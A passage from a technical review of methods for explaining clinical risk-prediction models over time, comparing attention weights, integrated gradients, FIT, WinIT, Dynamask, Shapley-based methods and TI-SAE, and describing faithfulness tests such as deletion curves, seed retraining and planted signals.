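The visit weight is only one factor in this product. Suppose visit 1 has a weight of 0.7 and visit 2 a weight of 0.3, but the other factors multiply to 0.1 for visit 1 and 0.5 for visit 2. The contributions are then 0.07 and 0.15, so visit 2 contributes about twice as much despite having less than half the weight. Choi and colleagues say the visit weight shows which visit is influential but not why. In this example, it doesn't even show which visit contributes more. The full formula is safer, but it treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed even though a different diagnosis would also change them.

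In Fuenlabrada, Martínez-Agüero and colleagues applied attention weights directly to the cells of the table. In one version, a small network computes separate weights for each patient, and the published heatmap shows their average. In the other, all patients share a single matrix of weights learned in training. Ventilation on day 1 has the same weight for everyone, so the matrix can't explain what was different about one patient's prediction.

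A high weight on an early day may also compensate for the network's fading memory. If only a third of day 1's signal remains at the end of the stay, a weight of 3 on day 1 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the last day. This might explain why the attention maps highlighted the first days even though day 1 scored only 0.26 in the noise test, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

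### Daily attention in intensive care

Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, examined daily attention in a much larger group of patients. They used up to 14 days from each of 56,841 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III that lasted at least two days. For each day, their LSTMs estimated whether the patient had sepsis, had a heart attack or received the antibiotic vancomycin. Using only data from earlier days, the models reached AUROCs of 0.876 for sepsis, 0.823 for heart attack and 0.833 for vancomycin.

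For each variable, an attention layer divides a total weight of 1 among the 14 days, so equal weights would be about 0.07 per day. Averaged over all patients, the weights were concentrated on the early days for all three outcomes. Kaji and colleagues attribute this to the importance of the days on which an event begins. For vancomycin, they add that a patient who gets the drug on the first day will probably keep getting it.

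The timing of the heart attacks offers a simpler explanation. Of all the patient-days with a heart attack, 66.4 per cent fell on days 0 to 2, where day 0 is the day of admission, compared with the 21 per cent expected if they had been spread evenly over the 14 days. Because most positive days come early in the stay, training is likely to make the network put weight on early data. This pattern reflects when heart attacks occurred in the data and doesn't show that the same measurement is more informative on day 1 than on day 8.

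The daily average has other weaknesses. Every variable has a total weight of 1, so a useless variable counts as much in the average as a decisive one. The layer also computes the weights from all 14 days at once, so day 2's weight can depend on day 9's data. A clinician therefore could not have seen the map of the complete stay on day 2. The network also makes a prediction for each day, but the map has only one set of weights for all these predictions.

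Kaji and colleagues point out that attention weights don't show whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction. They also found that the networks relied on doctors' decisions. The heart attack model gave weight to nitroglycerin, which doctors use to treat heart attacks, and the sepsis model gave weight to antibiotics. They conclude that a model based mainly on such data would only give clinicians back their own earlier judgements.

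### The dispute over attention

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights need not show what a model uses. They worked mainly with recurrent networks for text. They found that inputs with high attention weights did not necessarily have large gradients, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) recounts. They also found very different attention weights that left the predictions almost unchanged.

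Such alternatives are easy to construct when hospital data are redundant. Suppose the network's states for two days both contain the number 3. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weighted sum of 3, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The prediction stays the same, but the day highlighted on the timeline changes from the first to the second.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and changed each weight as if it were independent of the model. A trained network might never produce the resulting alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also used a simple diagnostic network to test whether learned weights are useful outside the original model. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights performed less reliably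 than the learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

The reply shows that learned weights can contain useful information, but a clinician who sees one highlighted day will probably assume that the other days mattered less. Equally good alternative weights are therefore a serious problem when the weights are shown to clinicians. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises work by Serrano and Smith, who removed words from texts to see how soon the model's decision changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked the words better than the weights alone did.

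Sundararajan and colleagues note that in an LSTM with attention, an input can affect the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state as well as through the attention weights. If those weights apply to the hidden states, a high weight on day 5 may therefore reflect something from day 1 that the network carried forward. RETAIN reduces this problem by representing each visit separately, and the Fuenlabrada networks do so by weighting the raw data.

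*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a more recent study of language models, also gives reason for caution. It examined instructions not to use a certain word. In cases where the model was very likely to use the word anyway, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The weights show where information is routed, but here they did not distinguish failures from successes. Hospital models may behave differently, but a researcher should at least compare their attention scores with the effect of altering the highlighted days.

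### A well-known hospital timeline

In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) published what may be the best-known picture of such a timeline. They trained networks on 216,221 hospital stays at two American academic centres. Predictions of death in hospital, made 24 hours after admission, had an AUROC of 0.95 at one centre and 0.93 at the other.

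The timeline shows the record of a woman with metastatic breast cancer, which contained 175,639 pieces of data. The model predicted a 19.9 per cent risk of death, compared with 9.3 per cent from a conventional score, and she died ten days after admission. The timeline highlights notes about infected fluid around the lungs, antibiotics and a nurse's record of a high risk of pressure ulcers.

However, the researchers made the picture with models that they had trained separately on each kind of data, such as notes or nursing charts. They did this for demonstration, because the same fact often appears in several places. A drug order may also appear in a note, and a model using both could put its weight on either. The published accuracy comes from a combination of three types of network using all the data, so the highlights don't explain that combined model's predictions. Rajkomar and colleagues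 present the case as a proof of concept and call for research on its clinical usefulness.

### Comparing the methods

Low scores mean different things under different methods, and so do high scores for values that staff did not measure that day.

| Method | Cost for one prediction | Access to the model | Values copied into gaps | What a day score of zero means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Gradients | Can score as highly as real measurements | The data match the reference, the model ignores them or their scores cancel out |
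| Temporal saliency rescaling | One map for the record and one for each day | Whatever the underlying method needs | Blanked along with the rest of the day | Blanking the day does not change the map |
| Dynamask | About 1,000 adjustments for each share of cells | Gradients | Often get low scores because they resemble the average | The moving averages serve as well as the real values, or are identical to them |
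| RETAIN visit weights | Almost none | A network built with these weights | Weighted together with the rest of the visit | The visit adds nothing directly but may affect the weights of other visits |
| One weight matrix for all patients | Almost none | A network built with this matrix | Weighted like real measurements | That day's values never reach the rest of the network |

Attention weights are easy to get only if the network already computes them. Adding them later means training a different model, and its weights don't explain the old model's predictions. Integrated gradients and Dynamask work with an existing neural network, but not with ordinary decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For a tree model with separate columns for each day, Shapley values are the better choice.

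All of these methods leave open how to handle the flags for missing measurements. With integrated gradients, the reference record needs a flag for each cell, and a path from "not measured" to "measured" passes through values that mean neither. Blanking a day in temporal saliency rescaling changes the flags as well as the measurements. Reporting the flags' share of each day's score separately helps readers see whether the score reflects an alarming result or the fact that a test was ordered.

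Integrated gradients with two clinically sensible references are a reasonable starting point for an existing recurrent network. If the same day ranks first with both, the researcher can replace that day's data and check whether the prediction changes. Dynamask is a useful addition for finding what changed during the stay, but scoring a persistently low blood pressure requires a method that compares it with a normal value.

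## Explaining a risk score that is updated during the stay

Every set of day scores belongs to one prediction. If a model makes a new prediction at each step, a stay of $T$ steps has $T$ sets of scores, so a week of data recorded every five minutes has 2,016. It is therefore necessary to state the prediction time when asking which day mattered. A culture from day 1 may dominate the prediction on day 2 but barely affect the one on day 9, when the model has a week of newer results.

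Adding up the timelines favors early days, because they appear in more of them. Suppose every day contributes one point to each prediction that uses it. In a 14-day stay, day 1 totals 14 points and day 14 totals one, although no day matters more than another. Dividing each day's total by the number of predictions that use that day removes this advantage. But the average for day 1 still covers predictions from all 14 days, while the average for day 14 covers only that day's.

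### Risk levels and changes in risk

A clinician may want to know why a patient's predicted risk is high, or why it is higher than yesterday. In this invented example, the two questions have different answers:

| Prediction time | Baseline | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of day 3 | 10 | +20 | +4 | +1 | none | 35% |
| End of day 4 | 10 | +18 | +3 | +2 | +9 | 42% |
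| Difference | 0 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +9 | +7 |

Day 1 contributes most to the 42 per cent risk, but day 4 contributes most to the 7-point rise. A doctor who opens day 1 to understand the rise will mostly find things the team already knew.

The scores of the earlier days change too, because new data can alter how old data affect the prediction. If a culture result on day 4 made an antibiotic from day 1 count for more, much of the rise could appear in day 1's score. Subtracting the earlier scores from the later ones also requires the same baseline at both times. If the baseline had risen from 10 to 12 per cent, that change would account for 2 of the 7 points.

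*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a system that sends a red alert when a patient's predicted risk of death, or its increase since the previous day, reaches a threshold. The system also plots Shapley values for every patient's prediction each day. These plots explain the level of risk rather than its increase, so a doctor who receives an alert about an increase may look at the wrong day.

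*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) adapts integrated gradients to explain increases in predicted risk. The reference record matches the patient's record up to a comparison time. After that, it keeps the times of all measurements but replaces each result with the last one before the comparison time. For example, if a patient's temperatures at noon, 1, 2 and 3 p.m. are 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9 °F, and the comparison time is 1:30 p.m., the reference values are 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1 °F.

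The method can score only results from after the comparison time, so an older result gets no score even if it has gained a new meaning. The scores also leave out the effect of staff ordering a test, since both records contain the test. They add up to the current prediction minus the prediction for the reference record. That reference prediction may differ from the risk the model predicted at the comparison time.

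To test the method, an intensive care doctor and two medical students rated explanations for 40 alerts from MIMIC-III, each triggered when the predicted risk of death in hospital rose by at least half, to at least 20 per cent. They judged that 57 per cent of the method's top three results showed deterioration, compared with 52 per cent for the best statistical methods, 33 per cent for attention weights and 24 per cent for random choices. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap widely. The ratings also measure only how plausible the explanations seemed, and a separate model triggered the alerts, so the explanations may not reflect how that model made its predictions.

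A comparison time can make an explanation more informative, as it did for one patient whose predicted risk rose from 62.3 to 86.2 per cent. The method selected diastolic blood pressure, which had fallen from 72 to 55, and mean pressure, which had fallen from 95 to 74. Neither of the later readings is alarming on its own. A statistical method selected an oxygen level of 100 per cent, which had not changed.

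Later methods also explain changes in the score directly. *DeltaSHAP* (2025) applies Shapley values to the difference between consecutive predictions. In *Delta-XAI* (2026), Kim and colleagues adapted 14 existing methods to this task and found that integrated gradients could outperform newer ones. Their own method, SWING, includes past observations in the path from the reference to the current record.

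### Crediting new data with a shift in the prediction

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT, which stands for Feature Importance in Time. It scores new observations by how much of the latest shift in the predicted distribution they explain. For the values $x_{S,t}$ of a set of variables $S$ at step $t$, the score is

$$I(x_{S,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\bigr)$$

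Here $X_{0:t}$ is the record up to step $t$ and $p(y\mid\cdot)$ is the model's predicted distribution of the outcome. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the shift caused by all the new data. The second is the gap that remains when the model receives only the new values of $S$. To estimate that gap, a second model draws plausible values for the other variables, and FIT averages the resulting predictions.

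For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence between a risk of $p$ and a risk of $q$ is $p\ln(p/q) + (1-p)\ln\bigl((1-p)/(1-q)\bigr)$. Suppose the predicted risk was 10 per cent yesterday and is 30 per cent today:

| New data the model knows | Predicted risk | Remaining gap | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.154 | 0 |
| Lactate only | 25% | 0.006 | 0.147 |
| Heart rate only | 5% | 0.324 | −0.170 |
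| Everything | 30% | 0 | 0.154 |

Lactate accounts for nearly the whole shift. The heart rate has a negative score because, on its own, it moves the prediction away from today's value. The sign of a score therefore doesn't show whether an observation raised or lowered the risk. A day on which the risk fell sharply can also have a high score.

If $S$ contains every variable, the second term is zero. FIT's score for a whole day is therefore the size of that day's shift in the prediction, which anyone can calculate from two consecutive predictions. FIT assigns the whole shift to the newest day, even if that day's data matter only in combination with older data.

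Using MIMIC-III, Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring observations from the records of patients whose predicted risk of death had changed greatly. The AUROC fell by 0.133 when FIT scored the observations and by 0.095 when the next best method did. For a model that predicted the use of ventilation and of drugs to raise blood pressure, several older methods did better than FIT on the same test.

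### Following an observation into later predictions

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, extended the idea to effects that appear later. Their method, WinIT, first measures $i(S)_a^b$, the size of the change in the prediction at time $b$ when the variables in $S$ are unknown from time $a$ to time $b$. The effect of the values at time $a$ alone is

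$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

When $b=a$, there is no second term. Later values of the same variable are removed along with those at time $a$ because they often carry the same information. Suppose removing the lactate results from days 2 to 4 changes the day 4 prediction by 20 points, and removing only those from days 3 and 4 changes it by 5 points. Day 2's lactate then scores 20 − 5 = 15 points for that prediction.

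WinIT adds up these effects over a window of predictions and divides by their number:

$$\text{score of } S \text{ at } a = \frac{I(S,a,a) + I(S,a,a+1) + \dots + I(S,a,a+m-1)}{m}$$

The number of predictions, $m$, equals the chosen window length, or less if the record ends sooner. If day 2's lactate scores 0 points for the prediction on day 2, 3 for day 3 and 15 for day 4, its score with a three-day window is the average, 6 points. On the evening of day 2, only the first of these is available, so the score is 0. A clinician who looks again on day 4 will see 6 points for the same measurement, because two more predictions are now included.

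The researchers tested WinIT on simulated data in which the outcome changed two steps after a spike in one variable. With a window of ten steps, WinIT almost always identified the spike, while FIT almost always missed it. On the MIMIC-III mortality task, removing each patient's 50 highest-scoring observations lowered the AUROC by 0.099 with WinIT's scores, 0.082 with Dynamask's and 0.073 with FIT's. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Tonekaboni and colleagues had selected patients with large changes in risk.

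### Fourteen methods and two patients

Yadav and Subbian's model predicts every five minutes whether circulatory failure will begin within the next 12 hours. They define failure as a lactate above 2 mmol/L combined with either a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that acts on the circulation. A seven-day record has 2,016 steps and 231 variables, or 465,696 cells. The model reached an AUROC of 0.972 on 5,069 test stays.

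The researchers applied 14 scoring methods to two patients, chosen because both had complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure. Five of the methods produce a single map of scores for the whole stay. The other nine produce a separate map for each prediction, and for these the researchers compared the maps at steps 199 and 200 for one patient and at steps 1,099 and 1,100 for the other. Both patients were in circulatory failure at those times.

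The maps changed sharply from one step to the next, although neither patient's condition was likely to have changed much in five minutes. Gradient-based methods assigned most of the importance to the current step and very little to earlier ones, which may explain part of the change. If a method always highlights the newest column, the highlight moves from step 199 to step 200, and a cell-by-cell comparison shows a big difference. Aligning the maps by the age of the data at prediction time would show whether the pattern itself had changed.

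Later data also influenced the scores for earlier predictions with occlusion, ablation and permutation, which all replace parts of the record. The model's attention mask should make this impossible by hiding later data from each prediction, so either the mask was faulty or the software combined the scores of several predictions. Cutting off the record at the prediction time before computing the scores would prevent both problems.

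The other methods had different weaknesses. Ablation and permutation altered one cell at a time, and their maps looked like random noise. FIT's scores jumped abruptly. RETAIN's high scores appeared mostly after failure had begun, which is too late for a warning.

Yadav and Subbian prefer learned masks. Dynamask and the related ExtremalMask, which also learns replacements for the hidden values, gave smoother scores that rose before or near the start of failure. The smoothness makes the maps easier to read, but Dynamask penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring steps, so its maps would tend to be smooth even if the model relied on a single lactate result.

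The comparison also favours the masks because the researchers tested the gradient methods on neighbouring predictions but couldn't test the masks this way, since both mask methods produce one map for the whole stay. A mask fitted to all the predictions at once also depends on what happened later in the stay, so to be useful during the stay it would have to be refitted at each prediction time. The repeated masks might be less stable.

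The findings are a useful warning about what can go wrong, but two selected patients can't show how often it does. Yadav and Subbian also judged the maps by eye, without measuring whether they were faithful to the model. The neighbouring maps came from periods when the patients were already in circulatory failure, which the prediction task excludes, so the model may behave more consistently at the times it was designed for. Yadav and Subbian present the maps as a tool for debugging models, not for making decisions at the bedside.

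### Finding the variables before the intervals

Frequent updates also make computing time a problem. *DynSurvX*, published in November 2026, reduces it by scoring the variables first and looking for the important periods afterwards. It explains survival models, which predict how long a patient will remain free of an event:

1. Treat each variable's whole series as one player and calculate its Shapley value.
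2. Keep the series whose share of the total absolute score exceeds a threshold.
3. Divide each remaining series in half, and keep dividing any interval with a large enough share.

Scoring five series over eight intervals each in a single calculation would involve 40 players. Scoring the series first involves only five players, plus any fixed facts. Each series that passes is then scored by interval in a separate calculation with at most eight players.

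The researchers tested DynSurvX on three datasets: 1,000 simulated individuals, 312 patients with a chronic liver disease, and 3,253 patients with breast cancer. DynSurvX needed 41 to 80 per cent less computing time than WindowSHAP. On the simulated data, its importance scores for variables and periods were closer to the theoretical values than WindowSHAP's. The two clinical datasets follow patients over months or years, so the method's usefulness for daily hospital records remains untested.

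The first step can discard a variable that matters only briefly. It can also miss opposite effects that cancel out, as WindowSHAP's adaptive version can. The researchers recommend trying other thresholds. Reporting each variable's contribution as a share of the total can also mislead when predictions change. If a variable's contribution falls from 4 to 3 while the total falls from 10 to 5, its share rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

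In the breast cancer data, the timeline depended heavily on the model. Three models performed about equally well, but one relied mainly on early and recent measurements, another on recent ones, and the third on the whole period fairly evenly. A hospital that replaced its model could therefore see different periods highlighted even if the predictions were no better.

*DynSHAP*, from September 2026, scores every combination of variable and time interval separately for each prediction horizon (how far ahead the model predicts). The most important day for predicting one-year survival may differ from that for five-year survival, so the reader needs to know the horizon as well as the prediction time.

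DynSHAP has a marginal version and a temporal one, which fills in unknown values with a linear forecast from the previous interval. The researchers applied both to Dynamic-DeepHit, a recurrent survival model, using the liver disease data. The marginal version attributed the prediction entirely to the latest interval, while the temporal version attributed more of it to the history. The marginal result is believable because the model's final layers receive the latest measurements directly, alongside a summary of the history. The temporal version may credit older measurements partly because they help predict the newer ones.

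Neither version was consistently more accurate in tests on simulated data. The temporal version had about half the marginal version's error for a second model, DySurv, but about twice its error for Dynamic-DeepHit, even though the researchers defined the correct scores by the same conditional approach that the temporal version uses.

### High scores for normal values

*GARLIC* derives its scores from attention weights and from learned links between variables. In its case study of a patient who developed sepsis, the scores followed a pattern that makes clinical sense. They were highest after hour 12, when blood pressure and bicarbonate fell while heart rate and markers of kidney trouble rose.

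The figure pairs these scores with a curve of the predicted risk. The researchers drew the curve by giving the model longer and longer parts of the record, but the scores come from attention across the whole record. A clinician at hour 12 could therefore have seen the risk shown for that hour, which uses only the first 12 hours of data, but not the score, which also depends on later data.

For another patient, who did not develop sepsis, GARLIC gave high scores to a stable heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and breathing rate around hour 21. The researchers consider these scores reasonable because stable values can be good evidence against sepsis, but they acknowledge that noise or patterns without a clear clinical meaning may also contribute. Since the scores don't show whether a value raised or lowered the predicted risk, a reader might mistake the high scores around hour 21 for a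 warning.

The researchers suggest penalising high scores for normal values during training. That would make the timeline look more sensible, but the model might still use those values in ways the scores don't show. They also suggest smoothing the attention weights, though they warn that this could hide brief changes that matter.

Rarely measured variables tended to have higher scores per measurement. The researchers attribute this to the greater share of information each measurement carries, but the scoring procedure also contributes, because it divides the scores of a variable's empty hours equally among its real measurements. If the empty hours' scores total 0.40, two measurements gain 0.20 each, while forty would gain only 0.01 each. A blood test can therefore score highly partly because it was done only once.

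### Reporting updated scores

A timeline for an updated prediction should come with four pieces of information:

- The prediction time, with the outcome and how far ahead the model predicts.
- The comparison time, if the scores explain a change, with the predicted risk at both times.
- The window of data that the scores cover and, for a method such as WinIT, the later predictions included in them.
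- The stability of the result, such as how often the same day ranked first at neighbouring steps.

For the patient in the first table, a report might read: "At the end of day 4, the predicted risk of death within 48 hours was 42 per cent, up from 35 per cent a day earlier. Data from day 4 contributed more to the rise than data from any earlier day. Day 4 also ranked first in five of the six preceding hourly predictions." During the stay, only earlier predictions are available to check the ranking, but an audit after discharge can also use later ones.

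The ranking of days can rightly change during the stay, because a new test result can make a different day more important. A change is more suspicious if no new data have arrived and the predicted risk has hardly moved. In that case, it would be safer to report a longer period, such as "days 3 and 4", than to name one day. The check for these changes should use the original scores, since smoothing them first could hide the instability.

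## Testing whether the scores describe the model

Stable scores can still be wrong. A method that always highlighted the day of admission would be stable whatever the model used. Faithfulness is how well the scores describe what the model uses, and an analyst can test it without asking clinicians whether the highlighted days look sensible. Starting with the quick tests saves work, because a method that fails them needs no further testing.

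### Comparing with random scores

The analyst first gives each day a random score to use as a comparison in the later tests, because replacing almost any data changes a prediction somewhat. Yeo and colleagues replaced randomly chosen events in intensive care records. One model's predictions changed by 0.022 on average when the replacement was the variable's median, but by only 0.002 when it was the patient's nearest other value. If replacing the events a scoring method picked changed predictions by 0.03, the method would be barely better than chance when the median was used, but the change would be fifteen times the random one when the nearest value was used.

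The comparison also needs many patients, since random scores put the right day first in a fifth of five-day stays. Even a method that clearly passes on average across a ward can mislead a doctor about one patient. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared a method's ranking with random order on 30 series of sales data. The method did clearly better on average, but in the deletion test the results varied between series by about as much as their average.

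Beating random scores shows only that the ranking contains some information about the model. An elaborate method should also beat ranking the days from latest to earliest, which is a harder comparison because the last day before a prediction often matters most.

### Deleting the highest-scoring days

Next, the analyst replaces the highest-scoring day, then the two highest, and so on, and records the prediction each time. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) gives a procedure in which the analyst ranks the parts of the record once, fixes the replacement rule and includes the reversed ranking as a control.

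Suppose a model predicts a risk of 60 per cent from a five-day stay, and 10 per cent when average values replace all five days. The scoring method ranks day 3 highest, followed by days 2, 5, 1 and 4. In this simple model, those days contribute 25, 11, 7, 5 and 2 percentage points, in that order.

| Days replaced | Highest scores first | Random order, on average | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
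| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 35% | 50% | 58% |
| 2 | 24% | 40% | 53% |
| 3 | 17% | 30% | 46% |
| 4 | 12% | 20% | 35% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Area under the curve | 24.6 | 35.0 | 45.4 |

The area summarises each curve in one number. For the first curve it is

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{60+10}{2} + 35 + 24 + 17 + 12\right) = 24.6$$

A smaller area is better here because it means the predicted risk falls sooner. For a patient with a low predicted risk, replacing days may raise the prediction, so the analyst should measure the size of the change instead.

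A good curve shows that the prediction responds most to the days at the top of the ranking, at least under this removal rule. It doesn't show that the sizes of the scores are right. Replacing the scores with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the same order, would give the same curve but make day 3 look much less dominant.

The prediction may also change because the altered record is unlike the training data, rather than because it has lost information. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, reduced this problem by training the models on series damaged in the same way. They replaced random blocks of one to seven time steps with noise, covering up to 80 per cent of a series. A hospital can do this only if it is willing to train a new model. The match is also imperfect, because training removed random parts of the series,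 whereas a deletion test removes the most informative ones.

Comparisons between models need care. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares two models that read electrocardiograms. Measured faithfulness correlated strongly with predicted risk (0.91 to 0.96). One model seemed to have more faithful explanations, but it also detected far more of the at-risk heartbeats. Its advantage disappeared when the comparison included only the 20 beats that both models had classified correctly. Comparisons of day-scoring methods should likewise use the same model and the same patients.

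### Keeping only those days

The opposite test keeps the highest-scoring days and replaces the rest, and a small drop in the prediction is a good result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this drop sufficiency, and calls the drop after deleting the top inputs comprehensiveness. In the example, keeping only day 3 lowers the prediction by 25 points to 35 per cent, and keeping days 2 and 3 lowers it by 14 points to 46 per cent.

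The two tests can disagree when two days contain the same warning sign. Deleting one of those days doesn't change the prediction, but keeping only that day preserves it. *TempShap* (2026) therefore deletes successive batches of cells, so a ranking does badly if it leaves in cells that can substitute for the deleted ones. A ranking from signed Shapley values beat one-at-a-time removal on every combination of dataset and model. All the methods nearly tied where one variable dominated and redundancy was rare.

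If a method passes, the kept days are enough for the model to reach roughly the same prediction, but other days might have been enough too. The test is also too easy for patients whose prediction is close to the one for an average record, because keeping any day, or none, gives nearly the same result.

### Training again with new random seeds

Repeating the explanation on the same model measures how unstable the explanation method is. Retraining the model with a different random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training, shows whether equally good models rely on the same days.

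Yeo and colleagues did the first check on their own method, which trains a network to find recurring patterns in a model's internal calculations. Across three seeds, 77 per cent of the matched patterns shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2 per cent by chance. Agreement on which patterns mattered most for the predictions was weaker, at 0.40, where the maximum is 1 and chance would give 0.07.

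They also compared five models of different types, which predicted death about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.858 to 0.873 on MIMIC-III. But agreement between the first model and the others on the most important patterns was only 0.09 to 0.16, where chance agreement would be about 0.06. So if the top day changes after retraining, the method may be accurately describing a model that relies on different patterns.

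An analyst might train five models from different starting weights and report how often each day ranks first. If day 3 ranks first in all five, the result probably doesn't depend on the starting weights. The ranking could still be wrong in all five models if the scoring method always favours, say, the last column of a record.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and computes the scores again. If a method's scores hardly change, they can't be describing what the model learned. For the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradients are the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, so new weights give new scores.

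*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) applies the cumulative version to time series, working from the output back to the input, and warns that scores can stay stable even as accuracy falls. For day scores, the network's structure is one likely cause. In a recurrent network, the last column passes through the fewest steps, so it may score highest even with random weights. If it does, attributing a late peak in the trained model's scores to the patients would require other evidence.

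Passing the test proves little, since a formula that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task and the data. Its modified test used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Two gradient methods passed, so the modified test gave no reason to prefer either.

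### Planting a known signal

For the last test, the analyst creates stays in which it is known which day determines the outcome. One way is to take real stays of at least six days, raise the lactate on day 4 for a random half of them, and make the outcome "yes" for exactly those patients. A new model trained on these stays should predict the outcome almost perfectly, but no better than chance when the increase in lactate is removed. If it does, day 4 should score highest in the stays with raised lactate.

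This design can still go wrong if the software fills gaps with earlier values after the analyst plants the signal. The raised lactate then also appears on day 5, and the model may use that copy, in which case a high score for day 5 would be faithful. Turbé and colleagues note more generally that a model may use only part of a planted signal, or information outside it. In their artificial data, two of six variables each contain a wave lasting 100 of the 500 time steps, and the class depends on the sum of the two frequencies. The model therefore has to use both waves and the order of their values.

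The planted pattern can also favour one method. Kim and Park made their artificial signals from groups of variables over segments of time, which is the structure their method is designed to find, and they warn that this may help it. A method that finds the planted day can find that kind of signal when a model uses it. Real warning signs may be weaker and spread over several days, so it is worth planting signals like that as well.

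### Five model types and three removal rules

Yeo and colleagues ran deletion tests on a much larger scale. They used the first 48 hours of 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, and trained models to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. Their own method, the temporal island sparse autoencoder or TI-SAE, works in three steps:

1. It takes the lists of numbers that the trained model computes for each variable at each hour. The model itself stays unchanged.
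2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input, reconstructs these lists from a dictionary of 1,280 patterns shared by all patients. It is sparse, meaning that it may use only a few patterns at a time. Each pattern combines a few variables and has up to four time windows, called islands.
3. A second network selects the windows that best reproduce the patient's prediction.

A window with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ gives hour $t$ the weight $\exp(-(t-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2)$. A window centred at hour 20 with a width of 3 hours gives hour 20 a weight of 1, hour 23 about 0.61 and hour 29 about 0.01. For one patient, the method found declining kidney function around hour 20, more serious kidney injury around hour 33 and coma around hour 46.

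The next table gives the average change in the prediction after replacing between 5 and 50 per cent of the events, highest scores first. Each replacement is the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. The first two models are transformers that sort values into bins, and the second had extra training beforehand. HyMaTE combines a transformer with Mamba layers, BAT works on a grid of times and variables, and STraTS is a transformer that uses the raw values.

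| Method | Binned | Binned, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | none | 0.016 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
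| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE leads on four of the five models. On STraTS it does much worse than integrated gradients. The researchers attribute this to STraTS averaging each layer's input and output, which blurs the differences between individual cells. The published figure for Dynamask on STraTS looks wrong. Its results for the six combinations of task and dataset average about 0.09, which would put Dynamask first.

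The test partly resembles TI-SAE's own training, which rewards the selector for windows that preserve the prediction when kept and change it when removed. This doesn't explain the whole advantage, because training the selector without the dictionary lowered its test score on MIMIC-III death prediction from 0.149 to 0.038. Removing the time windows lowered the score only to 0.145, so the test gives little evidence that the windows locate the important hours better, though they make the patterns easier to read.

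The ranking of the methods also depends on the removal rule. These are the results for the first model in the table:

| Method | Nearest other value | Median | Event deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.197 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.191 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.038 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.006 |

Integrated gradients ranks first when the test replaces values with medians, which also made up the method's reference record. Suppose a patient's lactate stays at 6 for ten hours and the median is 2. Integrated gradients can give those hours high scores because 6 is far from 2, and replacing the 6s with 2s can change the prediction a lot. If the test instead uses the nearest other value, which is also 6, the prediction stays the same and the high-scoring hours seem unimportant.

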